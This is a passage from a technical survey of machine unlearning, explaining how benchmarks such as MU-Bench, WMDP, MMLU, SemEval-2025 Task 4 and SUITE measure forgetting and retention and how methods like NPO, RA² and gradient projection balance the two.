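The UIS doesn't show which task suffered. After the full-task request in the previous section, Fisher had a UIS of 99.6% and SSD had 97.5%, so they look about equally bad. But on the retained photographs, SSD was much better than Fisher at outlines and clearly worse at depth. A developer who cares mainly about depth would have good reason to prefer Fisher.

The UIS also doesn't distinguish between a rise and a fall in a task's score. When Huang and colleagues' method removed the outline labels, the depth score on the same photographs rose from 0.860 to 0.870, and the UIS counts that rise as a deviation. It likewise treats forgetting too much and forgetting too little as equal errors.

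A more serious problem is that the original model, with no unlearning at all, would get a better UIS than most of the existing methods Huang and colleagues tested. For the outline request, its UIS would be 33.4% (lower is better). Its depth and surface scores match their references exactly, so only the outline task counts against it. Five of the six existing methods did worse. For the request to remove surface labels, the original model would get 17.3%, and all six did worse. Huang and colleagues' own method beat the original model on both requests, with 15.4% and 12.4%.

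The comparison shows that averaging over tasks can give an unchanged model, which has forgotten nothing, a better UIS than an unlearning attempt that damages other tasks. The problem is smaller for full-task requests, where every task has to change. For those requests, the original model would score 72.7%, while the better methods scored between 22% and 37%. A UIS for a partial-task request means little without the unchanged model's score for comparison.

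### MU-Bench and its separate models

*MU-Bench* (Cheng and Amiri, 2024), an earlier benchmark with "multitask" in its title, contains nine datasets for tasks such as classifying images, summarising chats, spotting spoken keywords and recognising actions in videos. Cheng and Amiri trained separate models for each dataset, except in text generation and image generation, where they started from existing pretrained models. The benchmark can therefore show whether an unlearning method works on many kinds of task, but not whether removing data for one task damages another task in the same model.

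Cheng and Amiri also reject the retrained model as a standard. They point out that retraining takes a lot of computation and that a retrained model may still do well on the deleted data. They add that two models can have different weights and forget equally well, and that an abstract target such as toxicity may not correspond to any identifiable set of examples. They instead judge unlearning by how poorly the model performs on the deleted data, how well it performs on retained and test data, how fast the method is, and how well the model resists membership inference.

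This greatly reduces the computation needed for testing, but it can count damage to the model as forgetting. Fisher's outline score on the forgotten room photographs was 0.49, compared with 0.76 for the retrained model. Under MU-Bench's rule, Fisher's lower score counts as more successful forgetting, but Fisher had become bad at outlines everywhere and scored only 0.46 on new photographs. The test-set score would catch this particular failure, but it would not help a developer decide how far performance on the deleted data should fall.

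### Tests for language models

Nobody can retrain a large language model for every request, so researchers rely mostly on standard sets of questions. Three of them cover different parts of the problem:

- **WMDP** consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. After unlearning, a lower score is better.
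- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. Researchers use it to check that general knowledge has survived.
- **RWKU** tests whether a model has forgotten a famous person. Its neighbour questions cover closely related facts that the model should keep. If the model has to forget a novelist, for example, a neighbour question might ask who directed the film of one of the novels.

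A good MMLU score is weak evidence that neighbouring knowledge is intact, and unlearning tends to do the most damage there. Because the score is an average over 57 subjects, it can also barely change when a model loses an entire subject. Suppose all the subjects are the same size and a model answers 59% of questions correctly in each. If unlearning reduces it to guessing in one subject, its overall score falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

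### Scores at chance level

Each MMLU and WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives

k = (score − 0.25)/0.75

A score of 50% therefore corresponds to getting a third of the answers right without guessing. Real models can also rule out some options without identifying the right one, so the formula is only a rough guide.

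On WMDP, 25% is a natural target for forgetting because it is the accuracy of random guessing. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) use it in place of a retrained model's score, because retraining was not feasible, and call it a conservative lower bound. A model that had never seen hazardous text might still score above 25% using ordinary knowledge of biology or computing, so a method that reaches 25% may have removed more than it should. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, since a model needs some information about the right answers to avoid them consistently.

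MMLU can be a misleading measure of preserved performance when a model scores at chance before unlearning, because its score cannot meaningfully fall. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on a Harry Potter novel and then used several methods to remove a tenth of its sentences. Plain gradient ascent had the highest MMLU score of the methods, 0.25, up from 0.23 before unlearning.

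The same model could no longer predict ordinary text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a perplexity of 31 is roughly like choosing among 31 equally likely words. On Wikipedia articles, gradient ascent raised perplexity from 30.8 to about 2 × 10⁴³. The small gain on MMLU doesn't indicate new knowledge. For instance, a model that always picks the same letter can score above or below 25%, depending on how often that letter is the correct answer.

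Tests on which the model had started above chance did detect the collapse. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 0.46 to 0.24. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, it fell from 0.66 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, in which gradient ascent lowered the MMLU score from 0.30 to 0.23. MMLU can therefore detect damage when a model has enough measurable knowledge to lose, but perplexity or a similar measure should accompany it.

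### LUME and the SemEval contest

Two related projects tried to test forgetting and retention together. One, *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to memorise 1,387 short documents of three kinds: invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. It assigned about half of each kind to the forget set and the rest to the retain set.

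Ramakrishna and colleagues tested each document in two ways. In the regurgitation test, the model continues the document from a point in its second half, and ROUGE-L measures the overlap with the real text. In the knowledge test, the model answers a question about the document and has to match the correct answer exactly. They also tested the model on MMLU and ran a membership attack on the Wikipedia biographies only.

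None of the four standard methods tested on the larger model both removed the forget set and preserved the retain set. Gradient ascent, GradDiff and a version of gradient ascent that penalises drift from the original model all reduced both the regurgitation and knowledge scores to zero, although performance on the retained documents later began to recover with GradDiff. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat the forget set as responses to avoid, did less damage, but the membership attack still worked well after ten passes through the data. All four methods lowered MMLU scores considerably.

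*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest based on the same documents. Twenty-four teams made more than 100 submissions. The teams submitted code instead of finished models, and the organisers ran it on documents the teams had not seen. Otherwise, a team could have trained a fresh model on the retain set alone and submitted that. The organisers also set a time limit.

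The final score was the ordinary average of three parts:

- **Task aggregate:** the harmonic mean of 12 scores, one for each combination of document type, test, and forget or retain set. The forget scores are reversed so that higher is always better.
- **Membership score:** 1 − 2|AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the attack's score. It is 1 when the attack does no better than chance.
- **MMLU accuracy.**

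A single low score reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary mean. If 11 of the 12 scores were 1.0 and the last was 0.1, the ordinary mean would be 0.93 but the harmonic mean would be 0.57. The final average does not penalise low scores in this way, so a team could offset a very poor result on one part with good results on the other two. The organisers therefore required the larger model to score at least 0.371 on MMLU, which is 75% of its score before unlearning.

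| Team (7-billion-parameter model) | Task aggregate | Membership | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

AILS-NTUA won by training low-rank adapters with a form of GradDiff, mixing chunks of the forget set with a much larger sample of retained text. Without the minimum, SHA256 would have won, even though its model lost nearly all of its measurable general knowledge. Corrected for guessing, the model's MMLU accuracy fell from about 33% before unlearning to 3% afterwards.

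The minimum score of 0.371 corresponds to knowing about 16% of the answers after correcting for guessing, so a team could keep 75% of the original score while losing half of the knowledge behind it. The organisers set no minimum for the smaller model because it was already close to chance. The top five teams on that model, including second-placed SHA256, all scored between 0.242 and 0.250 on MMLU, so that part of the score was almost useless for measuring retention.

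ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 means that the attack's AUC was about 0.02 or 0.98. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the model still contained some of the forgotten information, which would fit an AUC of 0.98. An AUC of 0.02 would mean the opposite error, where the forgotten biographies look less like training data than almost any unseen ones. The formula gives both cases the same score, although they need opposite corrections.

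The contest also doesn't measure whether forgetting one kind of document damages the model's memory of another, which is an important kind of multi-task damage. Every submission had to forget some documents of all three kinds at once, so the results don't show whether forgetting only stories would have damaged memory of biographies. The retain set tests other documents of the same three kinds, and MMLU tests knowledge far removed from them.

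*ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) concludes that membership attacks and ROUGE-based scores are not enough to establish successful unlearning. Later results from Tang and Khanna support that view. They retrained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 40 of the 400 questions and answers about invented authors that it had unlearned. Within 32 steps, the model regained 53% of the probability it had lost on the forgotten answers, evidently because much of the knowledge was still there.

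They also found that a better summary score can come with worse text. Their method adds a training term that pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten and retained text apart. At full strength, the term raised their combined score for forgetting and retention from 0.69 to 0.79. But when the model answered questions about the forgotten material, an automatic classifier's average probability that the text was coherent fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The forgetting metrics don't penalize garbled text, because it avoids the forgotten answer as effectively as a sensible reply does. At 30% of full strength, the combined score was 0.77 and the text was slightly more coherent than without the term.

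### When a change is too small to interpret

Even a well-chosen test has a limited number of questions, so scores vary by luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, a measure of that variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Tang and Khanna apply this idea to 13 scores for general abilities, including mathematics, coding and common sense. They compare the 3-billion-parameter model after SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, with the same model after SimNPO plus their own method. Eight scores were higher with their method added, and five were lower. The largest drop was on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the success rate dropped from 45.1% to 41.5%.

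Each of those two rates has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. If they are treated as independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so a fall of 3.7 points is only 0.67 standard errors. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. None of the differences for which Tang and Khanna could calculate a standard error exceeded 1.2 standard errors, and they describe general ability as preserved, not improved.

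That is a fair reading of the gains, but the losses need more caution. On HumanEval, the success rate would have had to fall by about 11 points to pass the two-standard-error threshold, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of coding ability. Both models attempted the same problems, and a problem that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing the models problem by problem could detect smaller changes. Because both models had already been through unlearning, the comparison measures only the effect of adding the new method, not how much ability SimNPO had already removed.

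Larger tests give more precise averages, but damage confined to one subject can still go undetected. The standard error of the MMLU difference in this comparison was about 0.6 points, which is roughly how far the average would fall if a model scoring 59%, like these two, dropped to random guessing on one of the 57 subjects. To find such a loss, researchers have to report the subjects separately, with enough questions in each to distinguish damage from luck.

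## Retain data and the retain loss

The commonest safeguard against this damage is to keep training the model on data it should remember while also training it to forget. The engineer adds two losses together, each with its own weight:

w₁G + w₂R

R is still the average loss on the retain data, and G is a forgetting loss, which falls as the model forgets. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) write several well-known methods for language models in this form in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*. The methods differ only in G.

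### Three forgetting losses

Let p be the probability that a language model gives to a piece of text in the forget set. Gradient ascent minimises

G = average of log p

This is the forget loss F with its sign reversed, so adding a retain loss turns it into GradDiff. But log p has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer to be forgotten from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers G by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of answers the model has already nearly forgotten, and each update changes parameters that the rest of the model depends on.

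Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a loss that can't fall below zero:

G = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning, and β controls how soon the loss levels off. The gradient is the same as for gradient ascent, except that each example's term is multiplied by 2p^β/(p^β + p₀^β). This weight starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as the model forgets the example. The table shows the effect for β = 1 and p₀ = 0.5.

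| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent loss | NPO loss | NPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | −5.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | −7.60 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for length instead:

G = (2/β) × average of log(1 + e^γ q^β)

Here q is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. A larger γ maintains the pressure to forget for longer.

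A bounded loss slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO), analysed a simple two-class model whose forget examples barely overlap. The model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between gradient ascent and NPO when they trained Llama-2-7B to forget 1% of the invented authors in TOFU. Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after six steps and then got drastically worse, with or without a retain loss. Stopping at the best step is possible in principle, but they found no clear pattern in when it occurs. NPO's results levelled off after several passes through the data and stayed there.

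### How much the retain loss helps

Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5 when using NPO to remove a tenth of the authors. General performance rose steadily with the weight. Surprisingly, forgetting also improved until the weight reached about 2. They suspect that retain data preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a retrained model would. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. The best weight also depended on the share of authors to be removed. They used 5 for half the authors and 12 for 90%.

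Adding a retain loss doesn't always preserve the model's other abilities. Xiao and colleagues removed WMDP's biology knowledge, its cybersecurity knowledge and knowledge of RWKU's famous people, using each forgetting loss alone and then with a retain loss. Each pair in the table gives the score without the retain loss, then the score with it. The RWKU column shows how closely answers about neighbouring facts match the correct ones.

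| Forgetting loss | MMLU after removing biology | MMLU after removing cybersecurity | RWKU neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.8 | 59.8 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 25.1 | 26.6 → 55.6 | 5.7 → 15.5 |
| NPO | 30.8 → 38.2 | 52.9 → 46.8 | 8.2 → 13.1 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 51.4 | 10.2 → 44.9 |

After the biology removal, gradient ascent and SimNPO left MMLU accuracy near chance even with a retain loss. NPO did only somewhat better, so a bounded forget loss doesn't guarantee that other abilities are preserved. The retain data was not necessarily the cause, because projecting out the part of the forget gradient that conflicted with the retain gradient raised MMLU from 25.1 to 53.0 for gradient ascent, with the same forget and retain losses.

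### Grading questions by distance from the topic

For a language model, the full retain set is all of its training text except the part to be forgotten, and a developer may not have that text or be able to use it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a common substitute that combines text close to the forgotten subject with general text such as Wikipedia articles. The choice of examples determines what the retain loss can protect.

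*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset called SUITE to test that choice. It covers four topics to forget: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to remove. The retain questions fall into 16 tiers by closeness to the topic. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Later tiers cover the Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, to show whether protection extends to subjects outside the training data.

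Three more groups of questions check for cruder mistakes. Questions in the first group copy the wording of a forget question but concern something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Questions in the second share a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The third group tests unrelated general knowledge.

Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget the disaster using a simpler dataset, LKF*, then tested the results on SUITE. LKF* has only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related subjects, with none from tier 0. The table gives the percentage of retained questions answered correctly. JensUn trains the model to refuse questions about the topic and to match the original model's output probabilities on retain data.

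| Retained questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | JensUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 86 | 64 | 85 | 84 | 88 |
| Tiers 6–15 | 48 | 19 | 38 | 45 | 43 |
| Tiers 1–5 | 36 | 14 | 21 | 38 | 36 |
| Tier 0 | 44 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar wording | 36 | 6 | 26 | 34 | 24 |
| Shared word | 70 | 42 | 58 | 56 | 64 |

NPO barely affected general knowledge but cut the tier 0 score by nearly two-thirds. RMU and JensUn did well on every tier except the closest one, where they scored zero. The tier 0 scores are all multiples of four, which suggests a test of about 25 questions, but the drops are too large to be chance. The RMU model also reacted to the word itself, breaking down at every capitalized "Challenger" but not at "challenger".

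The retain loss can look successful while this is happening. NPO raised the score on the retain questions used in training from the original model's 28% to 77%, but the score on unseen questions from tiers 1 to 5 fell from 36% to 21%. The model had memorised the retain answers without keeping the related knowledge. GradDiff and PDU, a method that treats retention as a constraint, showed the same pattern. All three train on the correct answers. Methods that match the original model's outputs or internal responses on retain data did less damage to performance on the unseen questions, possibly because their training objective doesn't push the model to change on the retain data.

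### What better training data changes

Peleg and colleagues then repeated the removal with SUITE's own training questions, which include tier 0, similar-wording and shared-word questions. In each pair below, the first number comes from training on LKF* and the second from training on SUITE. A fact counts as recoverable if the model still gives the answer to any version of any question about it.

| Method | Facts still recoverable (%) | Retained questions correct (%) |
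|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 → 36 | 39.5 → 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 → 0 | 47.1 → 50.5 |

Peleg and colleagues conclude that every method except RMU improved at both forgetting and retaining, but in their results NPO retained slightly less, although it forgot far more. RMU retained more without forgetting any better. GradDiff changed the most, going from one of the most destructive methods to a respectable one even though its loss stayed the same. These changes can't be attributed to the retain data alone, because SUITE also adds reverse questions to the forget set, in which the model has to name the event from a fact about it.

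JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, also addresses a weakness of fixed loss weights. Early in unlearning, the model still matches the original on retain data, so the retain gradient is tiny and the forget gradient dominates. Later the balance reverses. JensUn++ multiplies the forgetting loss by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, measured at the model's output, so that neither dominates.

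Even with SUITE's training data, the knowledge closest to the forgotten topics remained the hardest to protect. After the Llama model had forgotten all four topics in turn, its MMLU accuracy was between 57.2% and 58.9% across the five methods tested, compared with 58.0% originally. Tier 0 accuracy fell from 44% to 39% with JensUn++ and to between 17% and 31% with the other methods.

### Harmless questions in a forgotten context

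A model can also retain knowledge but use it less reliably when a forgotten subject comes up in the same prompt. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls performance in this situation forget-adjacent utility. One of its tests inserts forget-related content into ordinary MMLU questions. Another places a WMDP question before an MMLU question and scores only the MMLU answer. Neither change affects the correct MMLU answer, so if accuracy drops more than it does for the original model, the extra drop reflects the unlearning.

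They compared several methods on Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at similar levels of forgetting. RMU-LAT is RMU with adversarial training added.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

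The three unlearned models have nearly the same ordinary MMLU scores. But after a WMDP question, RMU's score is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers known fell from 41% in the original model to 6% with RMU and 23% with RA².

Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to where each method sends the model's internal response to hazardous text. RMU pushes it in a random direction, possibly into a region that the later layers can't use. RA², short for retain-anchored attraction, pulls it towards responses that the model already gives to harmless text. The method first collects 5,000 varied internal states from retain text, called anchors. For each token of forget text, it finds the three nearest anchors and minimises

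w₁ × Σ aⱼ(1 − cos(u, rⱼ)) + w₂ × ‖h − h₀‖²

In the first term, u is the token's internal state, rⱼ is an anchor and aⱼ is larger for closer anchors. The second term, the retain loss, compares the model's state on retain text, h, with the original model's, h₀, one layer further up.

Ling and colleagues reversed the first term so that it pushed forget text away from the anchors. Forgetting and ordinary MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43% to 24%. Cutting the weight on the retain loss from 260 to 80 lowered ordinary MMLU accuracy by only 1.3 points but accuracy after a WMDP question by nearly 14. RA² had a smaller advantage in this test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell from 73.0% to 50.6% with RA² and to 46.9% with RMU-LAT.

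### Repairing the closest examples separately

RA² changes where forgotten material goes. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* instead splits the retain set into "adjacent" examples, which resemble the forget set, and "remote" examples, which don't. It handles the two groups in separate stages.

The first stage ignores the adjacent examples. It raises the forget loss while holding the remote loss, R, at its original value, R₀, by minimising

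−F + λ(R − R₀) + (μ/2)(R − R₀)²

After each step, λ grows by μ(R − R₀). The penalty keeps rising as long as the remote loss is above its original value, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the weight in advance.

The second stage repairs the adjacent examples by following their gradient after removing the parts that would change the forget loss or the remote loss. This holds the average forget loss steady, but the losses of individual examples can still change. Suppose four forgotten images each have a loss of 3. If repair changes the losses to 0, 0, 6 and 6, the average is still 3, but the model recognises two of the images again. The method therefore also penalises changes in the spread of losses, using the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the average squared difference between the old and new losses when both sets are sorted and paired in order, which is 9 in this example.

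In the main experiment, an image classifier sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories and was then made to forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish were the adjacent examples. The table gives accuracy on new photographs. The average over all 99 retained classes was calculated from the published scores. SalUn and DELETE are both existing methods.

| Model | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else | Retained average |
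|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 81.0 |

DELETE and the two-stage method are only two points apart on average, but the model trained with DELETE lost almost all ability to recognise fish. Removing the spread penalty from the two-stage method raised accuracy on the other fish to 87.0%, but the model then recognised 19% of the aquarium fish in its training data, up from none.

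The results were weaker in other tests. On a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy fell from 81% to 25% on the forgotten group and from 90% to 75% on similar faces. The method also corrected most of the errors in a language classifier that had learned to treat toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal, but accuracy on harmless comments about the same people fell from 95% to 86%. An existing method, GDR, did almost as well on both types of comment.

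The method is also designed to push accuracy on the forget set as low as possible. A classifier retrained without aquarium fish would probably still put many of them in the "fish" category, because it would have learned that category from the other four kinds. By that standard, 2.3% accuracy is too low. A higher target might have done less damage to accuracy on the other fish.

### When the original retain data is missing

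All of these methods need suitable retain data, which takes time to collect. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four common tests, and cites the work of assembling them as a reason to avoid retain data when removal must be quick. A company may also have lost the right to keep the original data, in which case it has to use similar data.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, tested this with school science questions. Their method inserts a projection after certain layers to delete a few directions from the model's internal state. To choose the directions, it takes the internal states for the forget data, subtracts whatever they share with the states for 200 retain examples, and keeps the strongest patterns that remain. Further training then adjusts the directions using a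 weighted sum of a forgetting loss and a retain loss.

Wu and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B forget physics, chemistry, biology and earth science while keeping its knowledge of language and social science. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and the original model scores 1. Their overall score was the average for the retained subjects minus the average for the forgotten ones, so a perfect result is 1. To simulate missing retain data, they used only one retained subject in training and tested on the other.

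| Retain data used in training | All four removed at once | Removed one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Both subjects | 0.988 | 0.905 |
| Language only, tested on social science | 0.857 | 0.836 |
| Social science only, tested on language | 0.851 | 0.792 |

With a substitute, the method's score after removing the subjects one by one averaged 0.814, compared with 0.693 for the best existing method. Using the substitute still lowered the score by about 0.09, and by about 0.13 when all four subjects were removed at once. The method's design would suggest this drop, since a direction the model never uses for language questions may be necessary for social science questions.

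The test is fairly easy because both subjects come from the same dataset and use the same multiple-choice format. It also changes the test questions along with the training data, so any performance loss from the substitute is hard to isolate. When the four removals happened at once, RMU scored higher with either substitute than with both subjects.

Theoretical work also suggests that substitutes unlike the original data can reduce accuracy. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) presents a method that formally guarantees forgetting by adding random noise to the model, in an amount that depends on the statistical distance between the substitute and the original data. A more distant substitute requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy.

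### Volume, breadth and closeness

SUITE suggests that retain data needs careful design, but one test by Ling and colleagues suggests that a very small amount is enough. They ran RA² with 500 general Wikipedia passages as retain data, then with smaller and smaller subsets. They kept the total number of passages the same in each run, counting repeats, so each passage in the 25-passage subset was used 20 times as often as in the full set.

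| Different passages | MMLU | MMLU with inserted content | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.6 | 56.7 | 41.8 |
| 250 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 50.1 |
| 25 | 56.0 | 58.1 | 51.8 |

MMLU scores didn't fall steadily as the number of passages decreased, and the lowest score came with 250 passages. Accuracy after a WMDP question improved with fewer passages, but this is hard to interpret because the results don't include WMDP scores, and the models with fewer passages may have unlearned less. In a separate test, a version of RA² that had removed almost no hazardous knowledge scored 54.4% on the same measure.

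The two findings are compatible. MMLU can stay level while tier 0 accuracy falls sharply, as the SUITE results showed, so a steady score with 25 passages is little evidence that the model kept the nearest facts. RA² may also need fewer examples than most methods, because it edits only a few layers and its retain loss compares the model's whole internal state at every token. A method that trains on short answers gets much less information from each example, and the model can memorise the examples, as happened with NPO.

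Neither experiment separates the effect of the retain data's closeness from the effect of its volume. Ling and colleagues varied the number of passages but drew them all from the same general source, whereas SUITE's training set is both larger and more varied than LKF*. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) came closer to testing the kind of data directly in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 little-known people, such as the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi. One retain set covered things directly linked to each person, such as Varchi's birthplace, Florence, and another covered different people in the same profession. Both sets also included general knowledge.

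The set about other people preserved more performance on held-out questions with all three unlearning methods, but it was also more than twice as large (1,437 questions against 657). Because training went through the whole set each time, it also took more than twice as many steps. Bushipaka and colleagues recommend mixing both kinds of data, though their own balanced mixture didn't perform best overall.

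They also advise against the common practice of using one retain example per forget example in each pass, which produced little forgetting in four passes. The number of steps may explain much of that result too. Four passes with one-to-one pairing cover 392 pairs, compared with 7,204 when each pass goes through all 1,801 retain examples. When they ran the one-to-one version for 100 passes with one of the methods, its forgetting score rose from 0.30 before unlearning to 0.79, with no loss of performance on the held-out questions.

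No experiment has yet varied how close the retain examples are to the forget set while holding the number of examples and training steps fixed. Until one does, the safest small retain set is probably a mix of general data and some of the nearest examples, in varied wording. For the woman's partial-task request, the nearest examples would include the depth and action labels on her two photographs.

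## Combining the forgetting and retaining gradients

The gradient from the retain data protects other tasks, but a forgetting gradient that points the other way can cancel it. Several methods therefore compute the two gradients separately and combine them with a rule other than a weighted sum. These methods treat forgetting and retention as conflicting tasks and are based on ideas from earlier work on multi-task learning.

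### One example for every rule

Suppose a model has two parameters. Write r for the gradient of the retain loss R, and f for the gradient of the forgetting loss G, which falls as the model forgets. Let

r = (2, 1) and f = (−3, 1)

Both losses should fall, so the engineer combines the forgetting gradient f and the retain gradient r into a single vector d and takes the step −ηd. For a small step, the forgetting loss falls by about η(f · d) and the retain loss by about η(r · d). If either dot product is negative, that loss rises.

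Here r · f is −5, so the gradients conflict. (Chen and colleagues' κ is positive when they conflict, because their forget gradient points the opposite way.) The plain sum is (−1, 2). Its dot product with f is 5, so the model forgets, but its dot product with r is 0, which means the retain gradient has only cancelled the harm that forgetting would have done.

The plain sum can also fail badly when one gradient is much longer than the other. If f were ten times as long, at (−30, 10), the sum would be (−28, 11), and its dot product with r would be −45.

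The forgetting and retaining gradients often conflict in language models. Xiao and colleagues tracked both over 100 steps while removing cybersecurity knowledge with GradDiff, and found an average cosine of −0.40 between them, compared with −0.71 in the example. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, also found mostly negative cosines when they used NPO to remove news articles. The plain sum kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention. Theory predicts that the gradients align helpfully at the start of unlearning, but this requires a fully trained model and its full retain set, and the alignment fades as unlearning goes on.

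### Removing the part that conflicts

Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020 for ordinary multi-task training. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad removes the part of each that points against the other, then adds the results. In the example, the sum is (−0.5, 3.5), which lowers both losses.

Xiao and colleagues adapted PCGrad to unlearning by changing only the forgetting gradient:

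f′ = f − (r · f / ‖r‖²) r

This gives f′ = (−3, 1) + (2, 1) = (−1, 2), which is at right angles to r. Adding r gives d = (1, 3), whose cosine with the retain gradient is 0.71. Whenever the gradients conflict, the retain loss falls as fast as it would if the update used only the retain gradient.

In this example, f · d is 0, so the model makes no progress on forgetting. The engineer can restore some progress by giving r less weight. With r at half weight, d is (0, 2.5) and both losses fall at the same rate.

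PCGrad needs a separate backward pass to compute the gradient of each loss, and enough memory to store both gradients. Xiao and colleagues apply the projection to each module separately, so that a conflict in one module doesn't change the update in another. When they used gradient ascent as the forgetting loss to remove WMDP's biology knowledge, the model scored 53.0 on MMLU afterward with per-module projection, compared with 51.0 with a single projection across the whole network.

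*GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same projection but doesn't add r afterwards. Its method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), finds the update closest to f that doesn't raise the retain loss. In the example, that update is (−1, 2), which equals the plain sum of f and r because removing the conflict takes exactly one copy of r. With the longer forgetting gradient, (−30, 10), GRU would add ten copies and get (−10, 20), which still leaves the retain loss unchanged.

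A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of r, so GRU keeps a running average over recent batches. It also caps the length of each update. Wang and colleagues prove that, with a smooth loss and a small enough step size, GRU either reaches a local optimum of the forgetting loss or stops where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and the projection leaves no update. They suggest drawing a new batch in the second case.

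In tests on TOFU, adding GRU improved both forgetting and retention for every method tested. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the invented authors by gradient ascent, adding GRU raised the logarithm of its forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52. A value of 0 means that a statistical test finds no difference from a retrained model.

The projected update is guaranteed to leave the retain loss unchanged only for small, plain gradient steps. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. If the rescaling made both parameters move equally far, the example's (−1, 2) would become (−1, 1), and its dot product with r would be −1, so the update would harm performance on the retained data.

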